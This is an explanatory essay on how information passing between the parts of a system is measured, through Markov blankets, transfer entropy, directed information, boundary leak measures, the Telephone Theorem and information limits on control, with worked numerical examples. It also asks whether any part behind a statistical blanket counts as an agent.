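# Sparse communication between the parts of a system, and whether every such part is an agent

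## What does it mean to divide a system into parts that share little information?

In the study of complex systems, a system is a collection of quantities that change over time, such as the concentrations of molecules in and around a cell, the firing rates of neurons or the prices in a market. Any sorting of these quantities into groups divides the system into parts, but some divisions are much more useful than others. If two groups affect each other weakly, or only through a few other quantities, a scientist can study each group mostly on its own, and the line between them begins to look like a real boundary, like a cell's membrane.

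The first question about such parts is how to describe and measure what passes between a part and the rest of the system. The second is whether a part that fits the description is, for that reason alone, an agent, meaning something that perceives its surroundings and acts on them for its own ends. People argue about agency here largely because of the free-energy principle, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to this theory, a part behind the right kind of statistical boundary behaves as if it drew inferences about the world outside. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, quotes a 2018 paper in which Kirchhoff and others write that one can think of any system with such a boundary as a "rudimentary (or possibly sophisticated) 'agent'".

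### Partitions and couplings

A partition assigns every variable of a system to exactly one part. If V is the set of all the variables, the parts S₁, …, Sₖ together make up V and no two of them overlap:

V = S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₖ, with Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ = ∅ whenever i ≠ j

Any system of twenty variables can be divided into two parts in 524,287 ways, whatever the system is like. A few of these divisions are worth drawing because they shorten the description of the system. The computer scientist Judea Pearl points out in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* that a complete table of probabilities for n yes-or-no variables needs 2ⁿ entries, which is 1,048,576 for twenty variables. If the twenty fall into two groups of ten that are independent of each other, two tables of 1,024 entries hold the same information.

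Real parts usually do have something to do with each other, and one way to describe the connection is mechanical. Coupling is the direct influence of one variable on how another changes. Suppose that the variable x_u changes at a rate f_u(x), plus some random noise, where x stands for all the variables at once. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, express the coupling from x_v to x_u as a derivative:

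J_uv = ∂f_u / ∂x_v

J_uv measures how much the rate of change of x_u would shift if x_v changed slightly. If it is zero in every state of the system, x_v has no direct influence on x_u. Coupling can be one-way, so J_uv may be zero when J_vu is not. For example, the sun warms a stone, but the stone has no noticeable effect on the sun.

Sparse coupling means that most pairs of variables do not affect each other directly, so most of these derivatives are zero. The literature on the free-energy principle sometimes uses a much weaker condition. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) takes sparse coupling to mean only that no variable is influenced by all the others. A system of 100 variables would meet this condition even if each variable were influenced by 98 of the other 99, which amounts to 9,800 of the 9,900 possible couplings.

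### Measuring what two parts share

The other way to describe a connection leaves mechanism out and concerns only what an observer could learn. It starts from entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a variable:

H(A) = Σ p(a) log₂ (1/p(a))

The sum runs over the values that A can take. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, for someone who knows B. It equals the entropy of the pair minus the entropy of B:

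H(A|B) = H(A,B) − H(B)

Mutual information is the difference that knowing B makes:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

Part A carries as much information about part B as B does about A. This mutual information is zero when the two are independent. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* points out that it is also zero when either part never varies, because then there is no information to share.

Often the observer already knows some third variable, C. What A and B still share at that point is their conditional mutual information, which *The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026) glosses as the expected amount one learns about A from B "when you already know" C:

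I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C)

A and B are conditionally independent given C if, for every value c that can occur,

p(a,b|c) = p(a|c) p(b|c)

Guo, Yeung and Guo (2026), in *Characterizations of Conditional Mutual Independence*, state the standard result that A and B are conditionally independent given C if and only if their conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C), is zero. They also note that A, B and C may each stand for a group of variables, so the formulas apply to the parts of a system as well as to single variables.

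Let X be a fair bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability. A faulty copier passes X on to Y, and a second faulty copier passes Y on to Z. Each flips the bit with probability 0.1, independently. Z differs from X when exactly one copier flips the bit, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The entropy of an event with that probability is 0.68 bits, so seeing Z reduces someone's uncertainty about X from 1 bit to 0.68 bits, and I(X;Z) is about 0.32 bits. Neighbours in the chain share more information. For example, I(X;Y) is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* (2023) states the general result, known as the data processing inequality, that information about X cannot increase along a chain like this one.

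Now suppose the observer knows that Y is 1. Then Z is 1 with probability 0.9, whether X was 0 or 1. The uncertainty about Z is 0.47 bits given Y alone and still 0.47 bits given both Y and X, so I(X;Z|Y) = 0. X and Z share information only through Y. This makes Y a Markov blanket between X and Z, which is a set of variables (here just one) that makes the inside and the outside independent once its values are known.

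"Sharing little information" can therefore mean two different things. X and Z share a substantial amount by the plain measure, about a third of the information in X, but they share none by the conditional measure. Similarly, a cell and its surroundings may share a lot of information, all of it accounted for by the state of the membrane. The claims about agents rely on the conditional measure.

### Blankets in a graph

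Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in 1988 as a tool for reasoning with networks of probabilities. The networks are directed acyclic graphs, in which dots represent variables, arrows connect some of the dots, and following the arrows never leads back to the same dot. If an arrow runs from A to B, then A is a parent of B and B is a child of A. Each variable has a probability that depends only on its parents, and multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the joint probability of all the variables.

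Pearl's standard illustration has five variables. The season affects whether it rains and whether a garden sprinkler is on. Rain and sprinkler each affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. In symbols:

p(all five) = p(season) p(rain|season) p(sprinkler|season) p(wet|rain, sprinkler) p(slippery|wet)

The Markov blanket of a variable in such a graph consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. For rain, these are the season (a parent), the wet pavement (a child) and the sprinkler (the child's other parent). Someone who knows those three learns nothing more about rain from finding that the pavement is slippery. The blanket of slipperiness is wetness alone, and the blanket of the season is rain and the sprinkler.

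So five variables yield five blankets, one for each variable we could put inside. Bruineberg and colleagues make the same point with a network of twenty variables. One node has a blanket of six others, and choosing a neighbouring node as the inside gives a different blanket. The graph doesn't determine what is inside, so someone has to choose that first, and they could choose any variable in any such graph. This gives some reason to doubt that a blanket marks out something special.

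The children's other parents look like an odd inclusion, since no arrow joins them to the variable in question. They belong there because of colliders, which are variables that two or more arrows enter. A lecture from Duke University has a neat example. Two people toss fair coins independently, and a bell rings if the coins match. Neither coin carries any information about the other, so they share 0 bits. But take someone who has heard the bell. If the first coin is heads, the second is certainly heads; if the first is tails, the second is certainly tails. (Silence is just as good, since it means that the coins differ.) The report on its own leaves the second coin at 1 bit of uncertainty, and the first coin then removes all of it:

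I(coin 1; coin 2 | report) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

Two independent things can become dependent once you know a third. Pearl gives the example of a graduate school that admits people who have either high grades or unusual musical talent. Grades and talent will be negatively correlated among its students even if they are unrelated in the general population, because a student with poor grades must have been admitted for musical talent. Similarly, when the pavement in the garden is wet, finding that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely. If the blanket of rain includes wetness, it must therefore also include the sprinkler's state to remove this dependence.

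### Coupling is one thing and dependence another

As the two examples show, variables can influence each other without sharing information, and they can share information without influencing each other.

| Pair | Direct coupling? | Information shared | Shared when one also knows the third variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y, neighbours in the copying chain | yes | 0.53 bits | 0.21 bits |
| X and Z, the two ends of the chain | no | 0.32 bits | 0 bits |
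| The two coins | no | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| One coin and the report | yes | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The last row is surprising because each coin helps determine whether the bell rings, yet you can't predict the bell any better after seeing only one coin. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) works through a version in which the bell makes random errors, and each coin is still independent of whether it rings.

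Such cases depend on exact balance. If the second coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the first coin and the report share about 0.03 bits, so they are no longer independent. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) notes that influence without dependence is vanishingly unlikely to arise by chance but can be engineered on purpose. The possibility of engineering it matters more here than in most subjects, because regulators do something close to it. A heater that exactly offset the weather would hold a room at a constant temperature. A constant has no entropy, so the temperature would share no information with the heater that was keeping it constant.

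In systems that change continuously, the couplings are the derivatives J_uv, which come from the rules by which the system moves, while dependence comes from the probabilities of its states. The surprisal of a state is the negative logarithm of its probability, −log p(x). Heins and Da Costa show that when the probabilities follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, two variables are conditionally independent given all the others exactly when the mixed second derivative of surprisal with respect to both is zero. The coupling between two variables can be zero when this second derivative is not, and vice versa. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, compare the distinction to the one neuroscientists draw between anatomical connectivity, the wiring between brain regions, and functional connectivity, the correlation in their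 activity. They also warn that Pearl's recipe of parents, children and the children's other parents is safe only in graphs without loops. Organisms and their surroundings act on each other continually, so the recipe does not automatically apply to them.

Dependence also doesn't reveal which way the influence runs. If Z were the original bit and the copiers worked backwards from Z to Y to X, every probability in the copying example would be the same, and Y would still be a perfect blanket. This is why Pearl separates seeing from doing. Someone who sees that the sprinkler is on can infer that the season is probably dry, but not if they turned it on themselves. Predicting what an action will do requires knowing the couplings, so even a complete set of probabilities leaves a serious gap in the description of anything that is supposed to act on its surroundings.

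### The ordinary idea of an agent

In ordinary use, an agent is something that acts for ends on the basis of information. Philosophers and technical writers mostly accept this but disagree about how strict the definition should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and says that in a very broad sense agency is "virtually everywhere", since any two things in a causal relationship act on each other. Philosophers more often reserve the word for beings that act intentionally, which on the standard theory requires desires, beliefs and intentions that cause the right movements in the right way. Intermediate positions allow for agents without mental representations.

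Computer scientists' definitions of an agent vary in a similar way. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) adopts Wooldridge and Jennings's idea of an agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts on it in pursuit of goals. *Active Inference* (2026) recounts that the same two researchers offered a weak definition, centred on autonomy and goal-directed behaviour, and a strong one, which adds beliefs, plans, emotions and even a grasp of one's obligations. According to *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), some permissive approaches count thermostats as agents, and others count anything that maintains itself.

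Barandiaran and colleagues proposed an intermediate definition in 2009, which *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) summarises. It requires that an agent be distinct from its environment, that it can start actions in that environment by itself, and that goals or norms guide what it does. A Markov blanket bears on the first requirement but does not show whether a system has goals. The bit X in the copying chain has a perfect blanket and a causal influence on Y, which makes it an agent in the encyclopedia's very broad sense, but it fails Barandiaran and colleagues' test because it has no goals.

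## How is the information that passes between parts measured?

Communication between parts can be sparse in at least four senses. There may be few links, so that most pairs of parts have no direct coupling. The parts may rarely send messages. Each link may have a low capacity, so that even the best code would get only a little information through it at each step. Or the parts may depend on each other only weakly, so that their mutual information is small however many links there are.

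A system can be sparse in one of these senses and not in the others. Two computers connected by a single cable may exchange billions of bits a second. But if one computer always sends the same signal, the cable conveys no information from it, regardless of the cable's capacity.

Rare messages are the most misleading case. Suppose that a unit's state is 1 on 10 per cent of steps, at random, and 0 on the rest, and that the unit sends a pulse only when its state is 1. The link is silent nine-tenths of the time. But the receiver always knows the sender's state, so each step conveys the whole entropy of that state:

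0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits

A pulse is worth 3.3 bits and a silence only 0.15 bits, but there are so many silences that they supply nearly 30 per cent of the total. If the unit were in state 1 on half of all steps, it would convey 1 bit per step. Cutting the number of pulses by four-fifths therefore cuts the information by only about half. (Silence informs the receiver only if the link is reliable. Someone who couldn't tell silence from a cut wire would learn less.)

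### Giving information a direction

The 0.47 bits go from the sender to the receiver, but mutual information is symmetrical, so it doesn't show the direction. Conditional entropy doesn't show it either. H(X|Y) and H(Y|X) usually differ, but the physicist Thomas Schreiber pointed out in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) that the difference is H(X) − H(Y), which reflects only how variable each part is by itself.

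A common fix is to measure the mutual information between one part's present and the other's past. This fails when the two parts share a history. If two clocks alternate between 0 and 1 in step, the last state of either clock predicts the next state of the other perfectly, so this delayed mutual information is 1 bit in both directions, although nothing passes between them. Schreiber found the same thing in a simulated chain of 100 units, each taking input only from the neighbour on one side. At one strength of coupling, the chain settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps, and the mutual information between neighbours was 1 bit even though the units were neither producing nor exchanging information.

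Schreiber's solution, transfer entropy, is the information that X's past gives about Y's next value to someone who already knows Y's past:

T(X→Y) = I(Y_{t+1} ; X_t, …, X_{t−l+1} | Y_t, …, Y_{t−k+1})

Calculating it requires a record of both parts over time and two history lengths, k for the receiver Y and l for the sender X. The calculation starts with the uncertainty about Y's next value given Y's last k values, then subtracts the uncertainty that remains when X's last l values are also known. The result is in bits per step, and swapping X and Y generally changes it. For the two clocks it is zero in both directions, because each clock's own past already determines its next state. For the pulses it is 0.47 bits from sender to receiver and zero in the other direction.

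Transfer entropy can also detect an influence that delayed mutual information misses. In another of Schreiber's chains, the coupling was weak and he recorded only whether each unit was in the upper or lower half of its range. Delayed mutual information was zero in both directions, within simulation error. Transfer entropy was positive in the direction of the coupling and zero in the other. The positive value grew with the square of the coupling strength.

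### Adding up a whole exchange

The information theorist James Massey had defined a closely related quantity, directed information, in 1990. For two sequences of n steps it is

I(Xⁿ→Yⁿ) = Σ I(X₁, …, X_i ; Y_i | Y₁, …, Y_{i−1})

where the sum runs over the steps i from 1 to n. It takes in two whole sequences and returns the total number of bits for the run, so it normally grows as the run gets longer. *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021), a notebook that its author wrote partly to get the two definitions straight, lists the other differences. Directed information uses the entire history so far, where transfer entropy uses a window of fixed length. It also counts what X reveals about Y within the same step.

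Massey was adapting work by Hans Marko, who wanted to describe conversation mathematically. Marko tried his version on the recorded actions of two monkeys. He used "dictator" for the pattern in which one monkey behaved less predictably than the other and passed on more information than it received (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, *Directed Information*, 2026).

The advantage of adding everything up is that the total balances. Massey showed that

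I(Xⁿ;Yⁿ) = I(Xⁿ→Yⁿ) + I(Yⁿ⁻¹→Xⁿ)

The last term includes only what Y's past reveals about X, so same-step information isn't counted twice. Tsur and colleagues illustrate the law with a sequence X of fair coin tosses and a second sequence Y that always shows X's next toss. Over 100 steps the two sequences share 99 bits, all of which go from Y to X, and the directed information from X to Y is zero.

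Amblard and Michel (2012), in *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory*, divide the total further into the information that X's past gives about Y, the information that Y's past gives about X, and an "instantaneous" exchange within each time step. The instantaneous term is symmetrical, so if two parts respond to each other within a single recorded step, their exchange is counted in that term and its direction is lost.

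Directed information is also connected to Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing. Tsur and colleagues present a result by Maxim Raginsky about systems in which X and Y are the only variables. The average difference, in bits, between predicting Y from watching X and predicting it from setting X is exactly the information that flows back from Y to X. If there is no feedback, watching X is as useful for predicting Y as setting X. The result requires that no third variable drives both X and Y, and an observer can rarely be sure of that.

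### Leaks across a boundary

In deciding whether a part is an agent, the route that information takes between the part and its surroundings matters more than the total amount, as with the cell and its membrane. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposes two measures that count only the information that bypasses the boundary.

Critch divides the state of the whole world into four. The viscera, V, are the part's interior. The active boundary, A, consists of the features of the boundary that the viscera mainly control, and the passive boundary, P, of those that the environment mainly controls. The environment, E, is everything else. (The free-energy principle has a nearly identical division into internal, active, sensory and external states, although Critch builds the definitions separately, from Pearl's causal graphs.) With a prime for the next time step, the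 two measures are:

Infiltration = Agg I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = Agg I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

"Agg" stands for a way of combining the values from all time steps, such as their average or maximum. Both measures take a probability distribution over complete histories of the world and the division into V, A, P and E, and return a number of bits. Infiltration is in effect a transfer entropy from the environment to the viscera and active boundary, with a history of one step and the passive boundary added to the variables it is conditioned on.

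Zero infiltration means that someone who knows the viscera and the boundary could not predict the part's next interior state or action any better by also looking at the environment. The environment may still have a large influence, provided that it arrives through the passive boundary. Zero exfiltration means that someone who knows the boundary and the environment would gain nothing, in predicting what happens outside, from a look at the viscera. Critch also describes a part by a decision rule, which gives the probabilities of its next interior state and action from V, A and P alone. Such a rule can be exactly right only if infiltration is zero. (A living system, on Critch's definition, must also make decisions that keep this arrangement going.)

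A small example shows how the measure separates the two routes. Suppose the environment is a fresh coin toss at every step, the passive boundary copies the environment, and the viscera copy the passive boundary, both with a delay of one step. Every toss reaches the viscera through the passive boundary, at 1 bit per step, and infiltration is zero. If a small hole lets the viscera copy the environment directly on one step in a hundred, at random, the passive boundary still supplies about 0.955 bits per step, and infiltration rises to about 0.005 bits.

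Real boundaries always leak. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a plain-language account of Critch's idea, gives the examples of viruses, which get into people in ways they can't control, and brain waves, which spread into the fields around the head. If a boundary had to have zero infiltration and exfiltration, probably no organism would have one. Critch therefore asks only for an approximate boundary. The size of the leak then lets someone compare a healthy membrane with a damaged one, or choose between two places to draw the line.

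The choice of Agg affects such comparisons. A boundary that lets nothing through for 999 steps and 1 bit through on the thousandth has an average infiltration of 0.001 bits and a maximum of 1 bit. If that bit killed the organism, the average would be misleading. Neither the average nor the maximum measures how much a leak matters to the part.

The division of the boundary is also disputed. In a comment on Critch's post, Scott Garrabrant objected that some features of a boundary may be controlled by both sides or by neither. Garrabrant proposed instead to define the active boundary as the smallest part that contains all the information flowing from the viscera, and the passive boundary as the smallest part that contains all the information flowing from the environment, and to let the two overlap. Critch replied that one could score how much each side controls each feature and assign the feature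 to the side with the higher score. This divides the boundary cleanly, but the division may be arbitrary where the scores are close.

A more serious difficulty is that both measures depend on which histories are probable. A soap bubble in a sealed, still room would have very little infiltration, because nothing in the room varies enough to carry information into it. The same bubble outdoors would burst within seconds. Low infiltration is evidence of a robust boundary only if the histories include disturbances that could break it.

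### Where the measures go wrong

All these quantities are kinds of conditional mutual information, and conditioning on a variable doesn't simply subtract its influence. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) show this in *Information Flows?* with a unit that computes the exclusive or (XOR) of two sources, X and Y. As in the earlier example of the bell and the two coins, X and Y are fair tosses, and the unit's next state is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The transfer entropy from each source is 0 bits, although the two together supply 1 bit, so an investigator who tested the links one at a time would conclude that the unit was isolated.

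Conditioning on the other source overcounts instead. Each source of the XOR unit then supplies 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits, although the unit has only 1 bit of entropy. James and colleagues explain this by dividing the information that two sources provide about a target into redundant information, which both supply, unique information, which only one supplies, and synergistic information, which is available only from the two together. Conditioning on the second source removes the redundant information but adds the synergistic information, and all the information about the XOR unit is synergistic.

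The problem remains even with only two parts, because transfer entropy conditions on the receiver's own past. If Y's next state is the XOR of its present state and X's, the transfer entropy from X is 1 bit, yet an observer who sees only X learns nothing about Y's next state. James and colleagues conclude that transfer entropy does not measure a flow of information, and that directed information has the same flaw. This seems right as a criticism of the word "transfer", but the number is still a fair sign of influence in this case, since flipping X would flip Y's next state. Williams and Beer (2011), in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*, keep the number and split it into influence that depends on the receiver's state and influence that doesn't.

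Logic gates are an extreme case of this problem. *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (2014) also finds synergy in linear systems with Gaussian noise. Researchers had sometimes assumed that, in these systems, taking a third variable into account could only lower the transfer entropy.

Critch's measures avoid the worst of this by treating the whole environment as one variable. If the viscera directly computed the XOR of two outside units, infiltration would correctly be 1 bit. But the measures require observing the whole environment, and in practice some variables are nearly always missing from the record.

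An unrecorded common source can make it look as if one part is sending information to another. Suppose that a hidden source tosses a fair coin at every step, and that the result reaches X after one step and Y after two. Y then always repeats what X showed a step earlier, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, even though X does not influence Y. If the source were also recorded, conditioning on it would reduce the transfer entropy to zero. Conditioning also removes real but indirect influence from the measure. Amblard and Michel show that if a third part relays everything that goes from X to Y, the transfer entropy conditioned on the relay is zero. They stress that any such finding depends on which variables are observed and may change when another is measured.

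Schreiber's example from physiology has this weakness. In a recording of a sleeping patient with sleep apnoea, transfer entropy was larger from heart rate to breathing than the reverse, over a considerable range of scales. This fits the observation that the patient breathed in bursts that seemed to start when the heart rate crossed a threshold. But Schreiber acknowledged that heart rate and breathing could both be responding to a common trigger.

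Estimates get worse as more variables and longer histories are included. The simplest method counts how often each pattern occurs and treats the frequencies as probabilities. Two yes-or-no variables have 8 possible patterns with histories of one step and 2,097,152 with histories of ten, most of which will never occur in a record of ordinary length. Chance regularities in a short record also raise the estimate. Tsur and colleagues report a formula for this method's error. It implies that for two unconnected yes-or-no units recorded over 20,000 steps, where the true directed information is zero, the estimate will average about 0.0002 bits per step with a history of one step and about 0.07 bits with a history of five. Schreiber left one study unfinished because conditioning on many variables posed "immense numerical problems", and Critch's E would involve even more variables because it contains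 everything in the world outside the part.

For quantities that vary continuously, the result also depends on how finely they are measured. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, prove that if the present values of X and Y determine Y's next value exactly, without noise, the transfer entropy from X is infinite whenever Y alone leaves a continuous range of possibilities open. If X has no effect, the transfer entropy is zero. The finite values reported for such systems come from limited data and rounding. For example, suppose a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 is doubled and only the fractional part is kept. The original number and the result share 5.01 nats of information if both are sorted into 300 equal bins, and 5.70 nats with 600 bins. Bian and Bollt argue that comparisons are still meaningful if the bins stay the same. With 300 bins, multiplying by ten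 instead of two reduces the shared information to 3.40 nats, which fits the intuition that stronger scrambling lets less information through.

The length of the time step can change the measured transfer entropy. In the pulse example, the receiver always repeats the sender's state from one step earlier. Someone who recorded both units only every second step would miss the sender state that each recorded receiver state repeats, and would measure zero instead of the true 0.47 bits per step.

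Infiltration can also come out too high when the time steps are too coarse. In the example with the coin tosses and no hole, each toss takes one step to reach the passive boundary and another to reach the viscera, and infiltration is zero. If someone records only every second step, the toss appears to go from the environment to the viscera in a single step. The boundary's recorded state contains no information about the toss, so infiltration comes out at 1 bit, the highest value it could have. Critch leaves the resolution of the time steps to future work and doubts that it is crucial, but it is crucial in this example.

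## What can a part know and do through a narrow channel?

In 1961 the social scientists Herbert Simon and Albert Ando worked out how a system behaves when its variables fall into groups, with strong couplings inside each group and weak ones between groups. They called such a system nearly decomposable. Over a short period, each group settles into an internal balance almost as if it were alone. Over a long period, the groups influence each other, but only through aggregates such as totals and averages.

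In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Simon gives the example of a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the temperature is nearly uniform within each room but still differs between rooms. After a few days, it is nearly uniform throughout the building.

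Suppose two rooms have two cubicles each, and heat passes between cubicles in the same room 100 times as readily as between cubicles in different rooms. If the temperature difference between cubicles in the same room halves every 20 minutes, the difference between the two rooms' averages halves about every 17 hours. The cubicles in the first room start at 30 and 20 degrees, and those in the second at 18 and 12. Four hours later, the first room averages 24.2 degrees and the second 15.8, and the cubicles within each room differ by less than 0.003 degrees.

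A thermometer in the second room would have shown the same readings if the cubicles in the first room had started at 26 and 24 degrees. Someone in the second room could therefore learn the average temperature next door, but not which cubicle had been warmer. The best way to divide the building also depends on how long one watches it. The cubicles are useful parts for a few minutes and the rooms for a few hours, but after a week there is little reason to divide the building at all.

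### No gain from processing

Here, a part "knows" something about its surroundings if its state shares information with them. A thermometer knows the temperature in this sense, whether or not it has beliefs.

The data processing inequality limits this kind of knowledge. If X and Z are independent given Y, as they are when X affects Z only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

To see why, split the information that Y and Z together give about X in two ways:

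I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The second term on the left is zero, because Z adds nothing about X once Y is known. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(X;Z) can't exceed I(X;Y). For the chain of two faulty copiers, the equation becomes 0.53 = 0.32 + 0.21. The second copier destroyed 0.21 bits, and no later step in the chain can restore them.

Now let X be a part's surroundings, Y its Markov blanket and Z its interior. The interior cannot share more information with the surroundings than the blanket does, and the blanket cannot share more than its own entropy. A part whose only contact with the world is one on/off receptor can take in at most 1 bit per step. It may still build up a detailed picture by storing its readings, since the last 100 can hold up to 100 bits. Y must then stand for the blanket's history and not just its present state. The same limit applies to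 members of a group who can send each other only short messages.

The inequality doesn't account for the effort of processing. An encrypted letter and its plain text contain the same information for anyone who has the key, however long the decryption takes. A part may therefore be able to do much more after processing its inputs, even though it has gained no information.

### The telephone theorem

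The losses add up over a longer chain. With the same faulty copiers, the last of n copies differs from the original with probability (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2.

| Copies | Chance that the last copy is wrong | Information about the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 18% | 0.32 bits |
| 5 | 34% | 0.08 bits |
| 10 | 45% | 0.008 bits |
| 20 | 49% | 0.0001 bits |

If the message also includes a second bit that every copier reproduces without error, it contains 1.008 bits of information about the original after ten copies. This total approaches 1 bit as the chain gets longer.

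The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth generalised this pattern in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the game in which people whisper a message down a line. He considers a source surrounded by nested Markov blankets, each larger than the last. Information about the source must cross each blanket in turn to reach the distant surroundings, so the states of the blankets form a chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, with the source as M₀. According to the theorem, information about the source survives in the limit only if it is carried by a quantity that successive blankets share exactly, or come ever closer to sharing exactly.

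The proof starts from the data processing inequality. The information that Mₙ gives about M₀ can only fall as n grows, but it can't fall below zero, so it must approach some limit. Close to that limit each step loses almost nothing. Suppose, to take the exact case, that one step loses nothing at all. Then Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ give the same information about M₀, and someone who knows either of them learns nothing more from the other. For any two values that can occur together, it follows that

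p(M₀ | Mₙ) = p(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁)

The left side is a function of Mₙ and the right side is a function of Mₙ₊₁. The two sides are always equal, so their common value is the shared quantity, and it contains all the information that either message carries about the source. For the faulty copiers, the probability that the original was 1 approaches one half whatever the latest copy shows, so the shared quantity is constant and carries no information.

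In Wentworth's main physical example, a box of gas, the "blankets" are the complete states of the molecules at successive moments. Collisions amplify tiny uncertainties, so the details of the starting positions soon become useless for prediction. The energy, number of molecules and volume stay the same, and these are among the quantities physicists use to describe a gas.

Wentworth uses string to illustrate a loophole in the word "exactly". Someone cuts two new pieces to match a piece of string, with a typical error of σ in each, and throws the original away. They then cut two pieces to match each of those, and so on. No piece matches its predecessor perfectly, but the errors partly cancel in the average of all the pieces. After ten rounds, the average is still within about σ of the original length. If each piece were copied only once, the typical error after ten rounds would be 3.2σ and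 would keep growing.

The average survives because there are 1,024 pieces of string by the tenth round. A narrow channel doesn't have room for that much redundancy. If every copier in the earlier chain copied the bit three times and took a majority vote, the error rate per step would fall from 10 to 2.8 per cent, and 0.24 bits would survive ten steps instead of 0.008. But the copiers would have to handle three times as much traffic, so a part with a narrow channel can keep facts more reliably only by keeping fewer of them.

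### Is the theorem more than a tautology?

A reader commenting on *The Telephone Theorem* calls the mathematics "pretty tautological" and reduces the theorem to two claims. The first, which the reader considers true by definition, is that to predict M₀ from Mₙ, it is enough to keep the probabilities of M₀ given Mₙ. The second is that a quantity that keeps falling but can't go below zero must level off. The reader grants that the proof was not trivial, but objects that the theorem gives no way to find pressures, averages or other useful conserved quantities in a new system.

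The objection to the proof is fair, and there are two further problems. The first is that the surviving summary can be large. A chain that copies an encyclopedia without error satisfies the theorem, and its "summary" is the whole encyclopedia. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a few numbers are often enough to describe a distant object.

The other problem is that the theorem describes a limit, while real parts are a finite distance apart. If each copier flips the bit once in a thousand times, 0.56 bits survive a hundred copies, which is plenty for a part at that distance to use. The bit is still lost in the limit, but the theorem doesn't give the rate of loss. In Simon's building, the temperature difference between the rooms eventually becomes too small for any thermometer to detect. For the first day or two, though, it is the most useful thing to know about the building after the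 average temperature, and Simon and Ando's analysis suits this middle period better than the theorem does.

Wentworth argues that the theorem is useful because it narrows the search for what carries information over long distances. An investigator can choose any nested sequence of blankets, look for quantities that neighbouring layers share, and rule out everything else. Checking neighbouring layers should be much easier than calculating probabilities across an entire system. Wentworth also believes that most of the abstractions people use are summaries of information that is relevant at a distance. The theorem fits this idea but doesn't prove it, because it concerns what information survives in the world, not what people pay attention to.

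A later post on the mathematics of *Natural Latents* presents a successor framework and describes the handling of approximation as a major piece that had been missing. In a paper with the same main title, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) move from distance to agreement between observers. They consider two observers who make the same predictions about an environment but explain them with different hidden variables. They then give conditions under which one observer's hidden variables must be a function of the other's. This is closer to what two parts would need to understand each other, though it assumes that they already make the same predictions.

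### How much feedback can achieve

What a part knows also limits what it can do. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), the physicist Hugo Touchette and the engineer Seth Lloyd treat control as the reduction of uncertainty about a system's state. Let X be the state before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards and C the controller's own state, which selects the action. The controller's achievement is the fall in entropy:

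ΔH = H(X) − H(X′)

An open-loop controller acts without regard to the state of the system, so I(X;C) = 0. A closed-loop controller uses feedback, which means that its action depends on some measurement of X. Touchette and Lloyd proved that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

where ΔH_open is the largest reduction that any open-loop controller could achieve with the same set of actions. Feedback can improve on this by at most the information that the controller has about the system.

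Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, uses a single bit as its running example. Let the bit be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the controller either flip it or leave it alone. A controller without a sensor can't reduce the bit's entropy, because 0 and 1 are still equally likely after a flip. A controller with a perfect sensor can flip the bit whenever it is 1, so it always ends at 0. This removes 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the bit ends in the wrong state equally often, and 0.47 bits of entropy remain. The controller has removed 0.53 bits, exactly the amount of information the sensor provides.

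The general proof is short. Taking a measurement reduces the average uncertainty about X from H(X) to H(X) − I(X;C). From then on the controller is in the position of an open-loop controller that faces a narrower range of possibilities, so its action can remove at most ΔH_open more. (This is why ΔH_open must be the best result over all starting distributions. The measurement changes the distribution, and an action that is useless on average may work very well on the cases that remain.)

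The bound applies even to the heater that exactly offsets the weather, although that heater shares no information with the room's constant temperature. X in the bound is the temperature the room would have had without the heater. If the heater can only add warmth, any fixed setting shifts all the possible temperatures equally and leaves their entropy unchanged. The heater's setting must therefore contain all the information in X to cancel the variation completely.

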